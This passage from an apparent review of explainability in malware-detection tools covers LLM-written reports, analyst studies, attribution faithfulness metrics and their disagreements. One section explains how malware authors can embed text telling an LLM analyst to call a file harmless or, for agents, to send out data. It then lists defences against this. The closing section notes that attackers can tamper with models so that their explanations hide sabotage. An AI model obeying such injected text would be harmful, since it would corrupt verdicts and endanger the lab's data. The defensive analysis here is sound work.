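### Whether the report gives the reasons for the verdict

HeteroScan's classifiers received only the 55 numbers, not the name of any process or the address of any server, so a report that calls a connection suspicious because of its destination cannot be explaining the classifiers' decisions. The most important feature for one of the three classifiers was the total number of calls to Windows functions. Andam and colleagues nevertheless say that the reports describe the evidence the classifiers used, and readers may take them for model explanations. The main objection to the second view, that a report can be true but unrelated to the classifier's decision,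 therefore applies here too.

The problem can remain even when the language model sets the verdict itself. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) points out that a plausible rationale from the model need not reflect how it reached its decision, and cites earlier experiments in which models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their answers.

One solution is to calculate the verdict from the written claims. In MARS, the language model does not decide whether a file is malicious. It lists separate claims about the file, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed rule adds them up:

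$$S(x) = \sum_{c \in C(x)} w_{\text{type}(c)} \cdot m(\text{severity}(c))$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of claims about file $x$, $w$ is a weight for the category and $m$ is a multiplier that rises with severity. Suppose a model makes two claims about the example file. The packed section has a weight of 1.2 and severity 3, for which the multiplier is 1, so it adds 1.2. The memory-writing imports have a weight of 2.2 and severity 4, for which the multiplier is 1.25, so they add 2.75. The total is 3.95. With the thresholds that Choi set for the model Qwen3.5-397B, a file is suspicious from 1.75 and malicious from 3.5, so this one is classified as malicious. If the analyst finds the packing harmless, the score drops to 2.75 and the classification changes to suspicious. Supporters of the first view want this kind of check, and here the analyst can apply it to readable claims.

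The thresholds depend on the model, because some models list more claims than others or rate them as more severe. With the thresholds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same total of 3.95 would classify the file as benign.

Claim-based verdicts are more transparent than verdicts that a model gives directly, but they were less accurate for all six language models that Choi tested. Each model received the same evidence about 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, and the gap ranged from 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, was right in 99.7% of cases directly and in 90.6% through claims. These accuracies are weak evidence that the models understood the programs, since a simple classifier that used only the processor type, file size, entropy, packing and signature status had a balanced accuracy of 93.6% on the Windows files. The gap between the two methods is still informative because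 both were tested on the same files, though different weights might narrow it. No expert checked whether the claims were true, so a MARS verdict can follow exactly from its stated reasons and still be based on a false claim.

AsmRAG also ties its explanation to its verdict. It finds the known functions most similar to each function in the file, and scores the function by the malicious share of their total similarity:

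$$\alpha = \frac{\text{total similarity of the malicious neighbours}}{\text{total similarity of all neighbours}}$$

If three malicious neighbours have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 and two benign ones have 0.60 and 0.50, the score is 2.70/3.80, or 0.71. AsmRAG flags the function because the score is just above the threshold of 0.70. It classifies the file as malicious if it flags more than 15% of the functions, and the language model explains the flagged function that most strongly resembles the suspected family. The explanation therefore covers a function that counted towards the verdict, but only one of perhaps dozens.

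### Text inside a sample that addresses the model

A malware author controls nearly everything that a language model reads about a file, including its embedded text, function names, file paths and server addresses. The author can therefore write text aimed at the model, for example to present the program as harmless or to tell the model to ignore part of it. This is called prompt injection. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text and has no completely reliable way to keep them apart. A boosted-tree classifier does not follow instructions, so it is not vulnerable to prompt injection, although attackers can deceive it in other ways.

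How much damage an injection can do depends on the design. In HeteroScan, it could spoil the report but not the verdict, because the classifiers have already produced it. In a system where the language model produces the verdict, it could turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. An agent is the most exposed because it can also run tools, so an injected instruction might make it send data out or change something on the machine where it works.

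To reduce the risk, Choi marks all text taken from a sample as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. That helps, but the model still reads the text. Zeltser recommends measures that work even if the model obeys the attacker: running the agent in an isolated lab, allowing only the network connections it needs, and requiring a person's approval before it uploads files, installs tools or runs the sample. These measures protect the lab and the organisation's data but not the report, so an analyst should be suspicious of a benign verdict that relies on a file's own description of itself.

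## Fourth view: triage needs context and accuracy more than reasons for a score

Supporters of the fourth view doubt that a first-line analyst needs more to read about a file, whether that is a list of features, an account of behaviour or a written report. By the time the alert on the example file reaches the queue, an email filter, an antivirus product and a sandbox may already have produced results, some of them contradictory, and the analyst can also inspect the file directly. Studying how one of these detectors reached its score is rarely the fastest way to decide what to do. One participant in *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) said that analysts in their organisation had only ten minutes to triage an alert.

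An attribution also adds little evidence. It divides the classifier's score among the entropy, the imports and the missing signature, so it can change the analyst's mind only if the analyst has information about one of those properties that the classifier lacked. A note that the company's own developers built the program last week is useful new evidence whichever features produced the score.

The argument for accuracy is mostly that it saves time. In the earlier example, 595 alerts a day took about 99 hours to investigate. If engineers could lower the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.1% without missing more malware, there would be 195 alerts, which would take about 33 hours. To save as much time without removing any alerts, an explanation would have to cut the average investigation from ten minutes to just over three, and a bar chart seems unlikely to do that.

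### The Sandia pilot

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States reported what happened when they added feature attributions to the in-house software of an 11-person team that handled security incidents. A classifier already labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside Office documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree models, to show the ten most influential features as bars, with red for features that pushed towards malicious and green for benign.

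The researchers relied mainly on logs, because they did not want to interrupt the analysts. They added code that recorded clicks and cursor movements over the explanation. Existing audit records showed who had viewed an alert and whether anyone had promoted it to an "event", which means sending it for deeper investigation. In 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days after, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, of which analysts promoted 17:

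| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which the classifier called the file malicious | 3 | 2 |
| Events in which someone opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes those two events stayed open | 48 and 121 | 52 and 1,396 |

Analysts could already open explanations in an older display before the new one was introduced, but they seldom did so in either period. The researchers also invited all 11 analysts to answer 16 questions about trust and satisfaction, and only one responded.

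Nyre-Yu and colleagues had assumed that understanding the model's rationale would help with triage, but concluded that this premise was false. The analysts did not normally check a detector's reasoning as part of their work. They had the file itself and displays that developers had built from their feedback. They also seemed to trust the classifier already, and agreed with it in 15 of the 17 events. The researchers add that following the same manual steps for every file, whichever detector raised the alert, might help prevent bias.

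The table shows another reason for the lack of interest. The classifier had labelled only five of the 17 files malicious, and 11 benign. For most of these events, explaining the score would have shown analysts why one detector labelled a file benign when they had other reasons to investigate it.

These numbers are too small to show how often analysts would open explanations in general. If analysts open two out of eight, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The logs record only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right, so they cannot support the researchers' claim that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. The analysis also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, so it cannot show whether explanations helped analysts dismiss false alarms, which is most of triage.

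The tool was also hard to reach. Analysts saw the classifier's verdict in the dashboard where they recorded their conclusions, but to see the explanation they had to switch to a separate scanning program and open a fold-out menu. In one of the later events, nobody opened that program. The researchers held a day of training, but not everyone could attend, and some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the training.

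### What the model maintainers wanted

After the pilot, Nyre-Yu and colleagues looked for people who did question the classifier's output, and found them among its maintainers. They interviewed three maintainers for an hour each. The main maintainer looked for wrong predictions and borderline cases, determined whether each file was malicious, and decided whether to add it to the training data. All three were interested in attributions but wanted a different display.

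The interviewees' main complaint was that the tool did not show the model's confidence, which they said they would need to evaluate the output critically. They also pointed out that ten features out of hundreds account for only a small part of a prediction. The interviews led to a suggestion that the display should add up all the evidence on each side and show the balance. Some feature names were also obscure. An analyst who sees "pdf text keyword view" next to a long red bar has to guess what it means, then search the PDF for whatever triggered it.

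The interviews also revealed a possible feedback loop. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If analysts accept a wrong verdict and the maintainer uses their decision as a training label, the classifier learns to repeat its mistake. An attribution could help a maintainer notice this, for instance by showing that a run of detections that analysts had confirmed all depend on the same irrelevant feature.

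### What practitioners say they want

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 18 practitioners about machine-learning tools and explanations. False positives strongly influenced the choice of tools. Participants said that customers would throw out a product that raised too many false alarms but could tolerate missed attacks, because another product might catch them. This partly supports the fourth view's emphasis on accuracy. However, while ten participants named effectiveness as a factor in choosing a tool, ten also named usability, which includes how easily people can understand the output.

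Participants did not think hand-written rules were necessarily easier to understand. A matched rule usually shows what triggered it, but rules become complicated and the people who wrote them move on. One manager said that when colleagues are puzzled by an alert, they look for the person who wrote the rule to ask what it means. Replacing a classifier with rules therefore doesn't always make alerts easier to explain.

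The interviewers then asked participants to imagine that a tool had unexpectedly flagged a file, or another object from their own work, as malicious. They described four types of explanation and asked whether each would help:

| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had met it before |
|---|---|---|
| Features that most influenced the verdict | 15 | 3 |
| The model's confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar examples and their verdicts | 16 | 3 |
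| Highlighted history of the file or object | 16 | 4 |

This study and Sandia's measured different things, so their seemingly opposite results do not necessarily conflict. It is easier to agree in an interview that extra information would be helpful than to take the time to open a menu during an investigation. Only two of the 18 interview participants were security analysts, and seven were managers. Mink and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have given answers they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

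The reasons participants gave are more informative than the totals. Ten wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was correct, and nine so they could understand the security event. Nobody thought a confidence figure would help with the event itself. One manager compared machine-learning alerts to a car's "check engine" light, which signals that something is wrong but not what to do. He wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, who was attacking and why. An engineer wanted to see how experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. Analysts' questions to language models suggest a similar need for context. In a ten-month field study that Ndichu and colleagues summarise, the most common subject was the meaning of commands, at 31% of queries.

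Some participants also feared that explanations would cause information overload. One engineer said a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. An analyst suggested warning users that the tool can be wrong.

### What to show instead

Supporters of the fourth view would use the space in the alert for information from outside the classifier, such as the file's prevalence. A software inventory could show how many machines already have the file and how long they have had it. Of the 595 daily alerts in the earlier example, 95 (16%) are real and 500 are false. Suppose that 60% of the false alerts, but only 5% of the real ones, concern files already present on more than 50 of the organisation's computers. About 5 of the 305 alerts for these widespread files would be real, or less than 2%, compared with 90 of the other 290, or 31%.

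An analyst still shouldn't close every alert about a common file. In this example, an analyst who did so would miss about five malicious files a day, and the most widespread ones might do the most damage. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the malicious code reached thousands of organisations inside a signed update from a legitimate supplier, so its high prevalence and valid signature would have wrongly suggested that it was safe.

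A file's history is also useful. Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks, describes a triage screen that lists earlier detections involving the same file hash, filename, domain or address. Analysts may not look for such records unprompted. Kersten and colleagues observed 400 investigations and saw only one search for how often an alert had fired before, although analysts used their memory of related alerts in 87 of them.

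Knowing the affected machine's role can settle a case when the file alone is not enough. A program that writes into other processes' memory is normal on a developer's computer but alarming on a payroll server. Practitioners in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) said that without knowing a machine's role and place in the organisation's operations, analysts often cannot tell a real problem from a false positive. One complained that reports only list the addresses that communicated, so analysts have to find out where those systems are and what they are for.

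This context has to be in the alert itself, because analysts may not have time to look for it elsewhere. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts each triaged six real cases from their own SOC. They classified 60 of the 72 correctly (83%), but gave a valid reason for only 22 of those 60. Many complained of missing information, such as the role of a system or the owner of an address, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. With about five minutes per case, they could not find it in time.

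Some context is not in any database. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built a language-model assistant for a university SOC and compared its draft reports on 108 network alerts with the reports analysts finally filed. The assistant labelled 40 of the alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Each alert looked odd alone, but the analysts knew that students on this network often set up such connections. A SOC has to write down this kind of knowledge before its tools can use it.

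#### Confidence

Analysts also need to know how likely the verdict is to be right. One manager told Mink and colleagues that a confidence figure would allow a simple policy, such as manually investigating anything below 70%. A researcher disagreed, saying a figure like 72% makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer. That discomfort is a reason to pair the figure with a clear policy, since the uncertainty would remain even if the figure were hidden.

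The figure must also suit the place where analysts use it. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on equal numbers of malicious and benign files, and it gives the example file a 95% chance of being malicious. If $q$ is that figure and $\pi$ is the share of malicious files in deployment, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If one file in a thousand is malicious, the odds change from 19 to 1 in favour to about 53 to 1 against, and $p$ falls from 95% to 1.9%. This assumes that the malicious and benign files in deployment otherwise resemble those used for calibration. An alert that displayed the original 95% would mislead the analyst more than an alert with no figure.

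#### Similar cases and suggested actions

Microsoft has built several of these ideas into Copilot for Security. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that groups related alerts into incidents and shows the analyst similar past incidents, a suggested label and suggested containment actions. Despite the product's name, this part uses conventional machine learning, not a language model.

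To find similar cases, the system searches up to 180 days of the same organisation's incidents. It looks first for incidents that set off the same combination of detectors. If it finds fewer than five, it compares the incidents' other properties. It represents each incident as a list of about 40 numbers, which condense such things as the detectors, products and severity levels involved, and computes the cosine similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$:

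$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, and the system shows only matches above 0.9. Restricting the search to recent cases from the same organisation fits what participants told Mink and colleagues. One wanted examples from the last 90 to 120 days because attackers' campaigns change, and another said that examples from everywhere had confused people.

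Microsoft's security researchers examined the suggestions for 1,000 incidents and judged 94% of them relevant. That is encouraging, but a relevant case may not help an analyst decide faster or better. If the analyst who closed the earlier incident was wrong, the current analyst may also repeat the mistake.

A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) labels incidents as real attacks, false positives or "benign positives", a category that roughly corresponds to the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues described. It learns from the grades that customers' analysts gave to past incidents. The system displays a label only when it is confident enough to be right about 90% of the time, which happens for 41% of incidents. A second random forest suggests containing a user account, isolating a machine or stopping a virtual machine. In 2024, it could not yet suggest quarantining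 a file or blocking an address, two obvious responses to a malicious program.

In Freitas and Gharib's test, the system labelled 220 of the 1,149 real attacks as harmless, or 19%. They call this error rare and give a rate of 2.4%, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test, including those that were not attacks. The test included labels of every confidence level, so the rate among the labels that analysts see may be lower. Still, an analyst who relied on the suggestions could miss a substantial share of attacks.

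A suggested label is also a classifier's verdict, so an analyst who doubts it has the same problem as before. Similar cases are easier to check because the analyst can open them and see whether the resemblance is real.

Suggested actions have met more resistance. One manager told Mink and colleagues that a tool's suggestions might duplicate or conflict with the playbooks his SOC already had, which its leadership reviewed regularly. Most of the 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) rejected language models for core decisions such as incident analysis, although they valued them for routine work. In the university SOC, analysts used at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but deleted its recommended action in 34 of the 108 cases. Banstola and colleagues saw no analyst add a stronger action. These analysts evidently wanted help collecting evidence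 more than advice about what to do with it.

### Replies to this view

The Sandia pilot arguably tested the placement of explanations as much as their value, because analysts had the verdict in front of them but had to go elsewhere for the reasons. Other SOC tools have succeeded when their designers considered where and how information appeared. Kersten and colleagues put an investigation aid into the SOC's main console, and the four analysts who tried it collected more relevant information with fewer actions on serious alerts. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, spent six months developing language-model tools with a company's security staff, who went from scepticism to regular use as the tools came to fit their work.

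Analysts used the university assistant for only three tickets in its first four weeks. They did not want to rely on text that the model might have made up, even when it was correct. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the pages where the assistant had looked things up, which analysts normally attached to their own reports. In the last four weeks, analysts used the assistant for almost half of the SOC's tickets. Other things changed too, including the layout of the reports, so the screenshots may not fully explain the increase. These tools show that low use of a badly placed tool is weak evidence against its content. However, none of them displayed feature attributions, so they don't show that better placement would have made the Sandia tool succeed.

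A second reply is that reasons for a score can improve accuracy rather than compete with it, because someone has to find out why a classifier raises false alarms before fixing them. Sandia's maintainers wanted attributions for this purpose, though the interviews covered their interest and not their results. Guo and colleagues' experiment with LEMNA is better evidence, since retraining on the features behind each error reduced both false alarms and missed malware. Attributions could therefore reduce the false alerts in first-line analysts' queues even if those analysts never open them.

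Finally, context is sometimes not enough to decide a case. Suppose the example file is new to the organisation, resembles no earlier incident and was found on an ordinary laptop. Malware written for a single target would probably look like this, and so would a harmless program that a developer compiled this morning. Prevalence, history and asset records do little to help the analyst distinguish the two, so the decision has to rest on evidence from the file itself.

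## Do the explanations report what the classifier used?

When context doesn't settle a case, the analyst must rely on the file and the alert's explanation of its score. The explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the classifier used. If the bars for the example file highlight the imports but the classifier relied on the compilation date, an analyst who finds an innocent reason for the imports will close the alert without having examined anything that affected the verdict. The analyst can't detect this from the bars, which look the same either way, and nobody has a record of what the network used to compare them with.

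### Removing features and watching the score

Researchers get round this by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest, as FINER's test does with functions. If those features produced the verdict, the score should fall quickly. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, call the measure descriptive accuracy. For a file $x$ that the network $f$ assigns to class $c$, it is the score of that class after the software sets the $k$ top-ranked features to 0:

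$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Despite the name, lower is better. The example file starts with a score of 0.95. If an explanation ranks the imports first, the entropy second and the missing signature third, removing them in that order lowers the score to 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. If it ranks the signature first and the imports last, the scores are 0.85, 0.35 and 0.05. To compare methods, Warnecke and colleagues average these scores over many files, plot the averages against $k$ and take the area under the curve.

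A companion test keeps the top-ranked part and discards the rest, as in the CFGExplainer experiment that kept 20% of a program's blocks. For graphs, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, compute both. With $G$ for the whole graph, $G_s$ for the part that the explanation selects and $N$ for the number of graphs,

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G) - f(G - G_s)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G) - f(G_s)\big)$$

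A good explanation has a high first value, because the prediction changes sharply when the selected part is removed, and a low second value, because the selected part is enough on its own to support the prediction.

### Five more criteria

An explanation can pass these tests and still be useless in a SOC, for instance if it lists thousands of features or takes an hour to compute. Warnecke and colleagues therefore add five criteria to descriptive accuracy:

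- Sparsity is high when only a few features stand out. To measure it, they scale the attributions to the range from −1 to 1, draw a normalised histogram $h$ and compute the share that lies within a distance $r$ of zero, $\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx$. The larger the area under this curve, the sparser the explanation.
- Completeness means that the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns what the attributions add up to.)
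- Stability means that two runs on the same file give the same top features. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the top $k$ features from runs $i$ and $j$, the measure is the intersection size $\mathrm{IS}(i,j) = |T_i \cap T_j|/k$, which should be close to 1.
- Efficiency means that the explanation arrives without delaying the expert's normal work. There is no fixed limit.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot detach the explanation from the prediction by tampering with the input. This criterion has no formula, and Warnecke and colleagues judged it from published attacks.

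### Six methods on four networks

They applied these criteria to plain gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. They tested the methods on four neural networks rebuilt from earlier papers. One classifies Android apps by Drebin's features, another classifies PDF files by 135 features, and a third reads the raw bytecode of Android apps. The fourth looks for vulnerabilities in source code, not malware. The networks' accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%.

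The table gives the area under the removal curve, where lower is better:

| Method | Drebin features | Android bytecode | PDF features | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.206 | 0.574 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.213 | 0.625 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.213 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.257 | 0.571 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.405 | 0.764 |
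| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.565 | 0.869 |

Removing the Drebin features that integrated gradients ranked highest cut the score far more than removing those that SHAP ranked highest (0.446 against 0.891). LEMNA's result on bytecode is more worrying, because 0.983 means the score hardly changed when the researchers removed the instructions LEMNA had ranked highest. LEMNA's inventors designed it for security data, but it did worse here than LIME on all four networks.

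The other measurements, with sparsity and stability averaged over the four networks, were:

| Method | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (1 is perfect) | Time per app, bytecode network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.03 seconds |
| Relevance propagation | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.02 seconds |
| Gradients | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.03 seconds |
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.318 | 0.7 seconds |
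| LEMNA | 0.612 | 0.306 | 11 minutes |
| SHAP | 0.757 | 0.314 | 45 seconds |

One app from the GoldDream family illustrates the sparsity figures. After scaling the attributions and ignoring those below 0.2, Warnecke and colleagues were left with 14 features from relevance propagation and 2,048 from LEMNA. A reverse engineer can read 14 instructions in context. LEMNA also needed about an hour for the largest app, which had some 530,000 features.

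SHAP also failed on completeness. For one benign app it returned only zeros, while plain gradients gave an ordinary list. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA learn from altered copies of a file, so at least some of the copies must change the verdict. Few features make an app look malicious and many make it look benign, so randomly deleting features from a benign app almost never changes the verdict to malicious. In the Drebin data, at least 5% of the copies changed the verdict for only 31% of the benign apps. This problem matters less when explaining a flagged file than when a maintainer wants to know why the classifier let something through.

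Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and relevance propagation in general, and LIME when the network is inaccessible. Their claim that methods with access to the network do better on every criterion is slightly overstated. LIME had the best removal score on source code, and its average score over the four networks was better than that of plain gradients (0.582 against 0.600, where lower is better).

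A more serious limitation is that all four systems were neural networks. Integrated gradients does not work on boosted trees, and the comparison used the general version of SHAP, not the faster one for trees. The poor SHAP scores therefore don't show whether SHAP is faithful for a boosted-tree classifier like the EMBER2024 baseline.

### How the removal test can mislead

Setting a feature to 0 often describes a file that could not exist. If software sets the example file's entropy to 0 but leaves its byte counts unchanged, the numbers contradict each other. The classifier was not trained on any such file, so its score may drop for reasons unrelated to the original verdict. This is less of a problem for Drebin's features, because each one records whether a string is present, and an app without that string may well exist. The test is harder to trust for the measurements and counts that describe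 a Windows program.

Testing an explanation by removing features can also penalise a correct explanation. If high entropy and a packer's section name are each enough for the verdict, removing only the entropy leaves the score unchanged, even though the classifier used it. A similar error occurs when the classifier relies on something the file lacks. If the feature for a valid signature is already 0, setting it to 0 changes nothing, so an explanation that correctly ranks the missing signature first looks wrong.

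*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, concludes that tests of this kind have "severe limitations" as measures of faithfulness. It adds that a reader of a LIME explanation needs to know how closely the output of LIME's linear model matches the classifier's output near the file being explained.

Does it matter in practice whether the altered copies are realistic? *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares standard explanation methods with versions adapted to the rules of network protocols. Faithfulness here is a correlation that depends on replacing features with their mean values. For LIME, the correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These are the averages for the deep networks:

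| Method | Standard version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation, overtook integrated gradients. SHAP, which did worst on average in Warnecke and colleagues' removal test, came first both times. This study uses network traffic and a different measure, so the two don't directly contradict each other, but winning one benchmark is a weak reason to pick a method. Mean values are not always realistic either, so LIME's fall may reflect a test that penalises realistic explanations as much as a fault in LIME.

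### Later tests on Windows programs

Shokouhinejad and colleagues come closest to repeating the comparison on Windows malware. They trained a graph network on control-flow graphs from 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs and compared five explainers. The three gradient-based explainers, which included integrated gradients, were the most faithful, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. This result is consistent with the earlier advice to use the network's internals.

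An explainer only ranks edges, so the size of the scores also depended on how the team selected a subgraph from that ranking. Taking the top edges wherever they lie leaves disconnected fragments, which the network never saw in training. When the team instead grew one connected subgraph outwards from the strongest edge, GNNExplainer's accuracy nearly doubled over most of the range, even though the ranking was the same.

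Whether an explanation reports what the classifier used also depends on its level of detail. In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the equivalent of Fidelity⁺ was 0.675 for parts of a simplified control-flow graph but only 0.030 for parts of a finer graph of assembly instructions. The network evidently relied on the selected regions, but the instructions picked out within them made almost no difference. An analyst who treats those instructions as the reason for the verdict would be overinterpreting them.

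That evaluation counts only files that the classifier got right. This suits a study of the patterns a network associates with malware. But in a SOC where five alerts in six are false, as in the earlier example, the evaluation leaves out most of the explanations that analysts would see.

For tables of static features, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, examine what happens when features overlap. Packing, for example, leaves traces in a file's entropy, byte counts and strings all at once. Suppose $m$ features each reveal the same underlying fact and the classifier uses only one of them. If SHAP fills in missing features from what the known ones imply, which is the original definition, Mohseni and colleagues prove that every one of the $m$ features receives

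$$\phi_j = \frac{g(x) - \mathbb{E}[g]}{m}$$

where $g(x)$ is the classifier's output for the file and $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is its average output. If the entropy alone adds 0.40 to a score and four other features betray the packing equally well, the analyst sees five bars of 0.08. Four of them belong to features that the classifier ignores, and packing looks like a minor factor.

The attribution for a feature the classifier ignores can change sign when the data change. In the earlier example, the classifier returned 0.9 for high entropy and 0.1 otherwise. It ignored a packer's section name, but the name still received an attribution of 0.2. Suppose that in another collection only a fifth of the files with that name have high entropy. Their average score is 0.26, against 0.5 for all files. The name receives half the difference, or −0.12, so its bar turns from red to green even though the verdict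 is the same.

Replacing removed features with values from other files gives no credit to features the classifier ignores, but it creates unrealistic combinations of features. Mohseni and colleagues' measurements on EMBER2024 suggest that this is a serious problem. Headers, imports, signature data and data directories carry much of their information jointly, and replacing one of them with another file's values loses that joint information.

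Their experiment is less conclusive than their proofs. They added exact copies of 20 features from the 2018 EMBER data and found that the total attribution of the original 20 fell from 4.08 to 2.06, while detection performance stayed the same. With XGBoost, another tree-learning program, the drops in attribution were erratic, and some groups of features lost more than 80%. But a tree model must be retrained before it can use new columns, and during training it can split on either of two identical columns. SHAP may therefore have correctly reported that the new model used the copies.

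### Same file, different reasons

An analyst who asks for the same explanation twice and gets different answers will probably trust neither. On every network in Warnecke and colleagues' tests, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA repeated fewer than half of their top features from one run to the next. On bytecode, LIME repeated 1.7%. The three methods with access to the network's internals were perfectly stable because they involve no randomness. The more recent *Protocol-Aware Auditing* reports that standard LIME repeated its top features exactly in 6 of 12 settings. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 altered copies of each file, which probably explains part of the gap, since a larger sample would reduce the noise.

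*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) tested stability across nearly identical classifiers instead of repeated runs. The team trained random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees on Android apps and compared the explanations. LIME was the most stable method for detecting malware on four of five datasets, and SHAP's stability reached about 0.85 for naming the malware family. LEMNA's averaged below 0.4. LORE, which explains a verdict with a rule, gave contradictory reasons for one GoldDream app. Its rule required the app to send no text messages when the forest had 99 trees, but to send them when it had 100.

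Methods that describe a whole classifier can be even worse. In *Position*, Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) report that several such methods had a stability score of zero on malware in their own earlier tests. They warn that very different explanations for two members of one family could lead to a wrong attribution, because researchers assign samples to families partly by similarity.

#### Disagreement between methods

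Fan and colleagues also ran five explanation methods on the same classifier and apps. The average overlap between the methods' lists of top features stayed below 0.3, whether the lists contained one feature or twenty. For one malicious app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, in *Poster*, found much the same for a network that detects malicious PDF files. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produced identical lists of ten features. The list from LIME shared only one feature with them, the minimum length of an object. LIME ranked the number of JavaScript elements first, while integrated gradients ranked the average position of images first. Integrated gradients scored 0.777 for faithfulness and LIME 0.217, although the number of JavaScript elements sounds like a better reason for suspicion.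 The team showed the lists to a malware expert with ten years' experience, who asked whether the inconsistency came from the model or from the explanation method.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces these disagreements to how a method fills in missing features and how it counts effects that arise only when features are combined. Two lists can differ for these reasons and both be correct. Knowing this is of little help to an analyst, because an alert seldom states which choices its vendor made. Li and Gadyatskaya cite a user study in which practitioners knew that methods disagree and often resolved the disagreements arbitrarily, for instance by using their favourite method.

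#### Disagreement between copies of a model

Differences between explanations can also come from the model itself. In *Toward Trustworthy Deep Learning in Security*, Go and Lee (2018) retrained security networks with the same data, settings and training method. The new copies gave the same answers but focused on significantly different parts of many samples.

A recent result on Windows files looks similar. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) applies TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate a classifier, to the EMBER data. In every run, one feature had an importance close to 1 and the rest had almost none. The dominant feature changed from run to run, but it always came from a small set of entropy, import and string features.

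Fan and colleagues reason that a method which captures the real reason for a prediction should give the same explanation for similar models. That assumes similar models use the same features, and Go and Lee's experiment suggests that they may not. If two similar models do rely on different features, faithful explanations of them have to differ too. The assumption is fairly safe for forests that differ by one tree in a hundred, so LEMNA's low stability score there is probably due to the method itself. For retrained neural networks, nobody can tell from the explanations alone whether a difference comes from the model or the method.

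A vendor that retrains its classifier every month could change the reasons shown in its customers' alerts without changing any verdicts. An analyst who had learned that a certain bar in an explanation chart usually means a false alarm would then have to relearn that pattern.

### Explanations that an attacker has tampered with

Malware authors have a reason to forge the explanations that analysts read. Alharbi and Syed cite a 2024 systematisation by Noppel and Wressnegger, which covers two ways to do this. An attacker can change the file so that the classifier gives the same verdict but the reasons look harmless, or so that the classifier misses the malware and the reasons look normal. An attacker with access to the model can alter it so that its explanations hide what it relies on. A forged explanation could persuade a first-line analyst to close a true alert, or keep a maintainer from noticing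 that a model has been sabotaged.

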